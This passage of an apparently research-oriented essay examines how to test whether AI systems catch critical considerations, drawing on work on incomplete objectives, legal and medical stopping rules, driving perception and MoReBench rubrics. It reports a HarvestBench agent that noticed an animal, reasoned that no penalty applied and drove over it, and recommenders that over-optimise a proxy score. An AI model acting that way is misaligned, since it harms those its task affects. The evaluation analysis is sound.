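Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the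 total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system's score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the outcome can be worse than any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the set of possible states above any given level of value must be compact. Compactness roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the loss of well-being hurts more. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee of unlimited loss doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective.

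Suppose an AI system plans meals to be tasty and cheap, and its objective doesn't mention allergies. If chicken stock is the cheapest way to add flavour, the system will choose it more often than a cook who picked ingredients at random would. The model also raises a problem for short lists of critical considerations. A developer might leave salt off the list because the usual amounts are harmless, but the system could keep adding salt for flavour until the amount became dangerous.

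Several things weaken the result. It is a theorem about a model, so it doesn't show how often real systems meet the assumptions. An assistant that suggests one menu isn't optimising indefinitely, and if vegetable stock is just as cheap and tasty, the planner gains nothing by using chicken. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can help:

- Limiting the robot's impact. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, and its objective weighs the included ones as the person would, any rise in its score is a real improvement. But it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.
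- Updating the objective. The person checks the world at regular intervals and either revises the objective or switches the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first check. But if the robot never sacrifices anything without using it to raise its score, and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee an improvement by listing whatever matters most at the time.

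An incomplete list can therefore be good enough if someone keeps revising it. In the model, a person who combines both changes can even guide the robot to the best possible state.

### Recall targets in law and medicine

Lawyers and medical researchers often have to decide what share of the relevant documents they can accept missing. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find every relevant document in a collection too large to read. Software puts the most promising documents first, and the reviewers stop once they have probably found a target share of the relevant ones. Medical researchers use similar software to find studies for systematic reviews, which combine all the evidence on a question.

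Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, trace recall targets to legal search. They call 70 per cent a common heuristic that balances the effort of searching against finding a substantial part of the material. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) lets the user choose the target and gives 95 per cent as an example. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, also describe a trade-off between finding documents and limiting costs. Courts have sanctioned parties for missing a target, according to Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. These reasons for a target concern cost and legal obligations, not how much harm a missing document could do.

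Methods for checking whether a target has been met are more useful for safety than the targets themselves. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes one that guarantees a recall of at least 70 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. Reviewers pick documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then work through the ranked list until they have found all ten. They stop too early only if all ten are among the first 70 per cent of relevant documents on the list, which has a probability of about 0.7¹⁰, or 3 per cent.

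Lewis and colleagues warn against a simpler, widely used method, in which reviewers estimate recall from a sample after each batch of documents and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Reviewers who do this tend to stop too early. With ten relevant documents in the sample and a target of 50 per cent, they would on average have found only about 45 per cent of the relevant documents. An AI developer who kept modifying a system and retesting it until it passed could overestimate its coverage for a similar reason.

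Fletcher and Stevenson object that recall counts all relevant documents equally, although a large, careful study can matter much more than a small one. For 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, they compared the conclusions at the point where reviewers would stop with the conclusions from all the available studies. The conclusions concerned whether a test detects more than 75 per cent of people who have the condition, and whether it gives a false alarm for fewer than 10 per cent of people who don't.

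| Stopping rule | Same conclusion about detection | Same conclusion about false alarms | Average share of relevant studies found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at 70% recall | 88.9% | 96.3% | 75% |
| Stop when the 95% confidence interval no longer includes the threshold | 92.6% | 97.0% | 42% for detection, 31% for false alarms |

The rule based on confidence did slightly better with far fewer of the relevant studies, so recall was a poor guide to whether reviewers had enough evidence. But both questions are about an average over many patients, which one more study often changes very little. A search for a rare and deadly side effect might depend on the single study that reported it. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes choosing when to stop based on the expected value of the decision the search informs, given costs and the decision-maker's attitude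 to risk. That approach could give such a study appropriate weight.

### Relevance defined by consequences in driving

In research on self-driving cars, relevance often depends directly on harm. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) cites earlier work that calls an object relevant if failing to detect it could endanger the car or cause a collision. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) turns a similar idea into equations for motorways. It counts an object as relevant if it can change the set of paths the car could safely and legally take.

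Nobody knows exactly what other drivers will do, so Mori and colleagues assume the worst. They also assume the worst about the car itself until it has had time to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) towards a stationary vehicle. With the team's values, the car takes 1.5 seconds to react, may speed up by 10 metres per second every second until then, and afterwards brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Ignoring the size of the vehicles,

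- distance before it reacts = 36.1 × 1.5 + ½ × 10 × 1.5² = 65 metres
- braking distance = (36.1 + 15)² / (2 × 7) = 187 metres

The stationary vehicle is therefore relevant from about 252 metres away. If the car held its speed while reacting, the distance would be only 147 metres. Mori and colleagues report distances of up to about 250 metres for vehicles the car is catching up with and up to 400 metres in other situations. The detection challenge for nuScenes, a well-known driving dataset, excludes objects more than 50 metres away, though most of the dataset's scenes are in cities.

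Each distance follows from assumptions about reactions, brakes and traffic law that other people can check, so it is better justified than most recall targets. But Mori and colleagues separate what a car needs to perceive from how well it needs to perceive it, and address only the first, so their method doesn't provide an acceptable miss rate.

Deleting an irrelevant object shouldn't change how people would drive. *SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) used this idea to test its rules for city driving, with a program that predicts drivers' movements in place of a human driver. Deleting the objects classified as irrelevant under the rules made no detectable difference to the program's errors. Deleting the vehicles directly in line with the car did, even though these were only 5 per cent of the objects, so the test can detect at least some bad rules. But the program's predictions are too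 noisy to compare in a single scene, so *SURE-Val* compared errors across the whole dataset. One object whose removal would cause a crash could therefore have too little effect on the average to be noticed.

Other researchers measure how much an object changes a particular self-driving system's plan. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, explain why deleting one object at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left while two other vehicles approach. Deleting either one still leaves the car waiting for the other, so neither seems relevant. (Chiang and Lee's removal test fails in the same way when two dishes contain chicken.) The team instead starts with an empty road and adds one vehicle at a time, which shows that both matter.

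This method can also miss relevant objects. A vehicle in the next lane may not affect how the car drives on an otherwise empty road, but it becomes relevant if the car needs to overtake a slow lorry. A thorough test would therefore both add and remove objects, sometimes changing several at once.

Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a vehicle that stops before a junction and lets the self-driving car pass. The vehicle doesn't affect the car's plan, but a human-annotated dataset labels such a vehicle as relevant, which they see as a mistake by the annotators. However, the plan relied on knowing in advance that the vehicle would stop, and a cautious driver might watch it in case it didn't. An object's effect on a system's plan is also a poor standard for judging that system. If the system ignores a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't affect the plan and so counts as irrelevant.

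### How many tests a low miss rate requires

Anyone who sets a maximum miss rate has to decide whether it applies to each consideration or to each case. Suppose a prescribing decision involves five critical considerations, and a system catches each of them 99 per cent of the time. If its misses are independent,

- probability of catching all five = 0.99⁵ = 0.951

If its misses are independent, the system therefore misses something critical for about one patient in 20. It would catch all five considerations for 95 per cent of patients if it never missed two for the same patient, and for 99 per cent if its misses always coincided. To catch all five for 99 per cent of patients, a system with independent misses must catch each one about 99.8 per cent of the time.

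Showing that a miss rate is low takes many tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a "rule of three" that the statistician Hanley published in 1983 for surgeons whose patients had not yet had complications. If there are no misses in *n* independent tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 tests, the bound is 1 per cent, because a system with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The search method with ten relevant documents uses almost the same arithmetic, since 3/10 is the 30 per cent that reviewers may miss.

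| Upper bound on the miss rate | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The numbers in the table are rounded up slightly. They apply only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. If a developer takes one patient's record and changes the name 300 times, the results provide little more evidence than a single test would. Every test must also include the critical consideration. If one patient in 50 is allergic to penicillin, 300 ordinary patients will include only about six with the allergy. And if the developer fixes the system after a miss, passing the same 300 tests again is much weaker evidence than passing 300 new ones.

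Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound in later decisions out of caution may backfire. Suppose a hospital's current system has a well-established miss rate of 2 per cent, and a new one has had no misses in 100 tests. The new system's upper bound is 3 per cent, so a cautious hospital might keep the old one. But if every miss rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the new system's expected miss rate is now only about 1 per cent. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information about the likely rate, including what people knew before the tests.

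The statistics can't show which miss rate is acceptable, but the hospital can work one out from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose the system sees 10,000 patients with the allergy every year, pharmacists catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, and each of the rest harms a patient. If the hospital accepts at most one such harm a year on average, then

- maximum miss rate = 1 / (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.1 per cent

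Supporting that rate would take about 3,000 tests without a miss. The figures are invented, but the result depends on how many people the system could hurt, unlike a 70 per cent recall target.

### Systems that flag everything

A system can achieve perfect coverage by flagging every fact it finds. It would flag the penicillin allergy along with hundreds of facts that don't matter, and a busy doctor might overlook the allergy or stop reading the warnings. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found the same problem in driving, where a detector that misses nothing typically produces so many false alarms that its precision is close to zero. A car that reacted to every false alarm would keep interrupting its journey.

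A coverage standard therefore needs a limit on false alarms or on how much the system may flag. A system may still be able to meet the standard with such a limit. With one of the detectors, Ceccarelli and Montecchi achieved a weighted recall of at least 0.9 and a weighted precision above 0.8 under some of their settings. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli (2024) reports partial results in which filtering detections by relevance as well as confidence reduced both the risk of missing relevant objects and the likelihood of dangerous paths.

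How strict the limit should be depends on how the flagged items are used. Mori and colleagues accept false positives because their list is for testing perception, where an unnecessary item only makes the test harder. A list that triggers the brakes, or interrupts a doctor, has to be more selective. Cautious rules can also exclude very little. Storms and colleagues' rules for city driving excluded only 10 per cent of the objects considered.

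### Noticing a fact without acting on it

A system might identify a patient's penicillin allergy as relevant and then recommend amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. It would still get full marks on a test that asked only what was relevant. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) mentions a fatal crash that happened even though the self-driving system had detected the pedestrian. The system classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its predictions of where the pedestrian would go also varied.

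*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that a car must locate an obstacle to avoid it but need not classify it. Dropping classification would make the standard easier to meet, but the rest of the system would have to respond to any obstacle in the car's path, whatever its label.

Looking inside a system doesn't always show which facts affect its decisions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used more than 80,000 simulated scenes to test whether a driving model's attention weights show which objects affect its plans. They deleted each object in turn and called it relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then used the attention weights to guess which objects were relevant.

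With the most inclusive cut-off, the best method found the relevant object 98 per cent of the time on a straight single-lane road and about 85 per cent of the time at junctions. When two objects were relevant, it found only about half of them. With a stricter cut-off, when it picked out a single object on a straight road, that object was relevant only 25 to 28 per cent of the time. The model could therefore give an object a lot of attention without changing its plan because of it. (Some pairs of objects may have masked each other, since the team deleted them one at a time.)

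The pass-fail rule should therefore apply to what the system does as well as what it mentions. In the prescribing example, the system should recommend a drug that is safe for this patient. If a penicillin would otherwise be the best choice, the system's recommendation should also change when the developer removes the allergy from the record. People may disagree about the right response to smaller risks, such as traces of chicken from the soup pan. In those cases, a test can show that the system took the risk into account, but not that it weighed it correctly.

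### Hazards that are on no list

A system can pass every test on a list and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to include, so its score can be misleading. A similar problem arose in a US antitrust case where, according to Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, a law firm's summary, the defendants wanted to filter their documents with search terms before software ranked the rest. A court-appointed special master found their approach unreasonable, partly because they planned to measure recall only on the documents that remained. If the search terms had removed 40 per cent of the relevant documents and the software had found 90 per cent of the others, the defendants would have reported a recall of 90 per cent when the true figure was 54 per cent.

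Defining critical considerations by their consequences avoids part of the problem. Mori and colleagues' equations depend on an object's size, position and speed, so they could apply to a sofa on the motorway even if nobody had thought of sofas. This works because collisions follow well-understood physics. We have no comparable equations for working out which facts about a patient, or which considerations in a moral dilemma, could lead to serious harm.

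People could also check a random sample of what the system dismissed. Lawyers do something similar when they estimate elusion, which Lewis and colleagues define as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Suppose experts look at 300 randomly chosen facts that an AI system dismissed and find nothing critical. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the dismissed facts are critical. But if the system dismissed a million facts, up to about 10,000 could still be critical. The experts would also have to recognise a new kind of hazard when they saw it.

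## Deciding which considerations are critical when people disagree

To test whether an AI system covers the critical considerations, a developer first needs a list of them. People who disagree about what is relevant will also disagree about what belongs on the list, so a coverage standard only moves their disagreement to the writing of the list. Each decision about what to include then affects every later score.

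Research on AI evaluators suggests that their agreement can depend heavily on the criteria they use. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the evaluators' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 or 0.25, depending on the model, when each evaluator wrote its own criteria. The correlation was about 0.59 when they used identical criteria, which settled what counted before scoring began. Even lists of criteria by the same author can lead to different scores. For *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three lists for each programming task from the same instructions. Scores for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between lists as between repeated judgements with a single list.

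### Three ways to combine people's lists

Suppose an AI assistant has to book a restaurant for a group that includes Mary, and three of the guests say what it must take into account. Ann names {a, b, c}, Ben names {a, b, d} and Cara names {a, e}, where

- a = Mary's allergy to chicken
- b = parking nearby
- c = a quiet room
- d = a good view
- e = Cara's antidepressant, which can react dangerously with mature cheese

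A fourth guest, Dev, has a severe nut allergy (f), but nobody asked him. The safety-critical considerations are therefore a, e and f.

| Rule | Resulting list | Critical items missed | Items that aren't critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything anyone named | a, b, c, d, e | f | b, c, d |
| Whatever a majority named | a, b | e, f | b |
| Majority list, plus any item that an affected person can show would cause serious harm | a, b, e | f | b |

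The extra items reduce the choice of restaurants. Suppose 40 restaurants are safe for everyone, and requiring parking, quiet and a view each rules out half of those left. If the assistant treats every item on a list as a requirement, the list of everything leaves only 5 of the 40, while the other two lists each leave 20. The majority list is short, but it allows the assistant to book a restaurant that could put Cara in hospital.

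The third rule works best here, though it still includes parking, which is popular and harmless to omit. The group could apply the test of serious harm to every item, including the popular ones. The pass-fail list would then be {a, e}, and parking could count towards an ordinary score.

Asking more people makes the difference between the rules larger. Suppose one person in ten would notice a certain hazard, independently of the others. The chance that it gets onto the list is

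- everything anyone named: 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent with three people, and 99.5 per cent with 50
- majority: 2.8 per cent with three people, and practically zero with 50

A majority list therefore becomes less likely to include a rare concern as the group grows. The list of everything becomes more complete, but if each of the 50 people adds one pet preference, it also gains 50 items that don't matter. The third rule can include the hazard without the preferences if someone who noticed the hazard can show the harm.

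### Lists written by moral philosophers

For *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios an AI system advises a person, and in others it has to act on its own.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means a response that doesn't meet the criterion would be fundamentally flawed or incomplete, and negative weights are for things a response should avoid. A second expert then reviewed the list and could add, edit or delete criteria. The research team checked the result.

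About a third of the criteria, seven to eight per scenario, have a weight of +3, which means they are critical to a good answer but not necessarily to anyone's safety. In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas must decide whether to push on for the sake of medical research, although Alex, a climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The criteria with the top weight include stating a clear conclusion and conceding that Alex's friend Maya seems to want to continue. Several of the 20 criteria mention safety, but none requires the response to say that Alex could die.

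The instructions also told experts to choose criteria that would be "reflected in most good responses". Like a majority rule, this excludes eccentric criteria, but it could also exclude a criterion about a serious hazard that most good responses would miss.

An AI judge, GPT-oss-120b, decided whether responses met each criterion. The table shows the share of criteria for identifying moral considerations that the models met, with separate figures for their reasoning before answering and their final answers.

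| Model | Reasoning | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7% | 68.9% |

The paper's text gives 46 to 48 per cent for reasoning, but the figures in its table average 52.7 per cent. For many of the commercial models, the team could see only a summary of the reasoning. This may explain why Gemini's reasoning seems to leave out so much that its answers include.

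A score of 69 per cent doesn't show that models are worse than people. Experts also wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios, and their best essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 for the two sides of each dilemma. The scale of these scores is unclear. If it runs from 0 to 1, the experts met a little over half of the criteria by weight. If it runs from −1 to 1, as the formula printed in the paper does, they met about 77 per cent. Either way, trained philosophers left out a good deal that other philosophers had listed. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's commentary, adds that the test rewards explicit mention and doesn't reliably distinguish medium-quality reasoning from high-quality reasoning.

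The judge is about as reliable as a second expert. Averaged over "yes" and "no", its F1 with an expert's decisions was 0.77, compared with 0.75 between two experts. The paper reports a kappa of 0.75 between the experts, but an average F1 of 0.75 on yes-or-no decisions corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. Errors of this size may cancel out over thousands of criteria, but they can decide a pass-fail test of one critical consideration. Judges don't necessarily agree more on the most important criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges had a kappa of 0.53 on the criteria weighted as core, and only 0.31 when they judged the best of the three systems.

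### Models that wrote the lists themselves

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models wrote the analysis. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task for 100 of the scenarios. GPT-oss-120b then judged whether each criterion on the philosophers' list made the same underlying point as something on the model's list. The table shows the weighted share of the philosophers' criteria that each model's list captured, next to the model's score for its open-ended answers.

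| Model | Model's own list | Open-ended answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers do. But the figures for the lists are probably too high, because the judge counted two criteria as a match if they shared an "underlying evaluative point", a looser test than the one it used for the open-ended answers. A vague item such as "considers everyone affected" might match several specific criteria. The results for small models also raise doubts. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either the task is very easy or the judge's standard is too loose to separate good lists from mediocre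 ones.

A rough calculation shows how much leniency could matter. Suppose the judge recognises every real match, but also says yes to a share *q* of the criteria that the model's list missed. Ignoring the weights,

- true share captured = (reported share − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.2, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 89 to 86 per cent. If *q* is 0.5, it falls to 78 per cent, and Gemini's falls to 67 per cent, which is below the score for its open-ended answers. Nobody knows the value of *q*, because Zhu and Lazar don't report a human check of these matches. They could have estimated *q* by asking the judge to compare each philosopher's list with a model's list for a different scenario. For *RubricBench* (2026), which uses stricter matching, experts checked 200 items and agreed with the automatic matcher on 79 per cent of them.

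Zhu and Lazar also compared lists for all 500 public scenarios by measuring how similar the criteria were in wording and content. They found no close match on the models' lists for 46.5 per cent of the philosophers' points. This figure probably overstates how many points the models missed, because two criteria can make the same point in very different words. The models therefore likely capture between 53.5 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, a range too wide to support a claim about safety.

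The kinds of points the models left out matter more than the number. On 100 scenarios chosen because the philosophers' lists had the most unmatched points, 36 per cent of the points that only philosophers made were about consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 15 per cent of those that only models made. Many of the models' extra points were about how to present an argument, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion. But both the philosophers and the models missed points that could be critical. In one scenario, an AI system must decide whether to release cooling aerosols that could prevent deaths in a heatwave but disrupt the monsoon. Only the philosophers' list included whether the system had a duty to tell humans about the dilemma, and only DeepSeek V3.2's list included whether the effects could be reversed.

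Model-written lists may be weakest where safety is at stake. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tests how well lists help an AI judge choose the better of two responses. In one domain, according to the paper, human lists better capture "rare, high-stakes distinctions", such as safety caveats. There, human-written lists led to the right choice 92.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 using its own lists was right 51.2 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Across all domains, a method that learned its criteria from difficult pairs of responses came within 0.3 percentage points of the human lists, so better ways of writing lists can close much of the gap.

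Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers broke their own rules. GPT-5.4 judged 44 per cent of the public criteria too specific to appear in most good responses, and rewrote them with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. The average score for open-ended answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. The criticism is fair by *MoReBench*'s own standard, but a safety list needs a different one. Replacing "notices the chicken stock in the soup" with "considers guests' dietary needs" would let more assistants pass without making Mary any safer.

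### Knowing a consideration and using it

Here, knowing a consideration means that a model names it when asked for a list, and using it means that the model takes it into account in a decision without a reminder. Zhu and Lazar asked for at least 20 criteria, which is a strong reminder to look for things that are easy to miss. Their results are therefore evidence about what models know, and they acknowledge that a model could write a good list and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters.

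They also point out that a good answer selects and organises considerations instead of listing them all. This is a reasonable defence for omitting the climbers' grant funding, but a poor one for omitting the danger to Alex, unless the recommendation shows that the model took that danger into account.

Safety depends on use because most people who consult an assistant don't first ask it for a list of hazards. Suppose an assistant names Mary's allergy in 99 of 100 trials when asked what matters, but accounts for it in only 80 of 100 when asked to plan a dinner. A host who just wants a plan faces a miss rate of 20 per cent, not 1 per cent. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, raised the same concern about tests of moral competence. Many of those tests highlight the morally relevant features in advance, which may inflate scores by removing the need to notice them.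 (Lazar is an author of both papers.)

*HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, provides more direct evidence. When the instructions mentioned morality, every model killed far fewer animals, as long as it could reason before acting. Under neutral instructions, one model considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, noted that the instructions set no penalty, and drove over a pig. It had noticed the animal without a reminder but gave it no weight. It is unclear whether the moral instruction worked by reminding models of the consequences or by making them think the test would score morality. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

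If a model knows a consideration but doesn't use it, a fairly simple remedy could be for a developer to have the assistant list the relevant considerations before every plan and check the plan against them. Zhu and Lazar didn't test whether this improves answers. The assistant would also have to pick out the critical items, and GPT-5.4's lists contained about 36 criteria per scenario.

### Who may add an item

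In *MoReBench*, only the expert writer, the expert reviewer and the research team could decide what went on a list. More than half of the experts were from the United States. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also called *MoReBench*, suggest repeating the work across cultures because most of the experts came from Western countries. Expertise in moral philosophy helps people judge arguments, but they wouldn't learn about Cara's antidepressant from it.

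The best argument for giving affected people a say is that they often know about the harm and will bear it. Everyone who is going to eat, including Dev, should be able to add a consideration. Somebody else needs the right to add considerations for people who can't speak for themselves, such as small children and unconscious patients, and for the pig if harm to animals counts.

Moral theories support this to different degrees. One theory *MoReBench* covers, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, compares the strongest complaints that individuals could make against a principle, without adding up benefits and harms across people. Cara's complaint about a dangerous reaction is much stronger than anyone's complaint about having fewer restaurants to choose from, so her item belongs on the list however many people vote against it. A utilitarian, who does add up benefits and harms, would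 agree in this case but could disagree with a contractualist about a warning that interrupts 10,000 doctors to spare one patient a rash. Measuring annotator agreement can't settle which theory a developer should follow.

AI models could also suggest items cheaply. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that model-written lists ranked medical notes in much the same order as clinicians' lists, at about a thousandth of the cost. The paper warns that two lists can rank notes identically while emphasising different aspects of care, and that clinicians are still needed to define correctness. Someone should therefore investigate a model's suggestion before deciding whether to add it to the list.

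### Screening out mistakes without silencing a minority

If anyone can add an item, some people will add items that rest on false beliefs. Checking each claim is a better way to remove these items than voting, because a vote also removes true claims that few people know about. A pharmacist can confirm that Cara's drug reacts with mature cheese and that the reaction is dangerous. If Ben adds "no microwaved food" because he thinks it causes cancer, someone can check that claim and leave the item out because it is false. Popular items need the same check, since a majority can share a mistake.

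*MoReBench* let reviewers add a criterion without explaining why but required a reason for deleting one, a rule that would help here. It also told reviewers to delete criteria that assume moral claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. That makes sense for a test that tries to be neutral between theories, but it would be risky for a safety list because it could remove a serious concern just for being controversial. Other annotators can help judge whether a reason makes sense, as they did in VariErr, but they shouldn't be able to veto a minority's item.

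Sometimes nobody can check a claim in time. If overlooking a real hazard would be 1,000 times as bad as asking the restaurant an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 1 in 1,000. Applying this rule to hundreds of speculative hazards would soon cause too many false alarms, so unconfirmed items should have a review date.

Facts can't settle every dispute about what is serious. A guest may say that eating pork by accident would be a grave violation of his religion. A doctor can confirm that the pork wouldn't injure him, but that doesn't address his objection. The developer should decide which kinds of harm count before looking at individual items, and explain the decision to the people it affects. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to call a harm minor because avoiding it would be inconvenient.

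### Revising the list after an incident

*MoReBench* reviews its lists before any system uses them, and there appears to be no published procedure for revising such lists after an incident. A procedure could help, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regularly revising an incomplete objective can make it safe under some conditions.

Suppose the assistant books the dinner and Dev has a reaction to almonds in the dessert. An investigator should first find out whether his allergy was on the list. If it was, and the assistant overlooked it or booked the restaurant anyway, the assistant is at fault, and adding another item to the list would not fix the problem. Here, the allergy was missing because nobody had asked Dev, so the group should add it and change who gets asked next time.

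The new item should be broad enough to cover new cases and specific enough to test. "Almonds in this restaurant's tart" would prevent only a repeat of the same accident, while "dietary needs" is so broad that the assistant could meet it by mentioning the subject. "Every guest's allergies, checked against the ingredients of every dish" meets both requirements. The developer should then test the item on restaurants and guests unrelated to the incident.

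A long period without accidents does not by itself justify removing an item, because the hazard may be rare and not have come up, or the item may have prevented accidents. Cara's item can be removed when she stops taking the drug and her doctor says the danger has passed.

Each version of the list also needs a date, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. If the assistant covers Mary's allergy and Cara's drug but not Dev's allergy, its coverage is 100 per cent on the old pass-fail list and 67 per cent on the new one, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.
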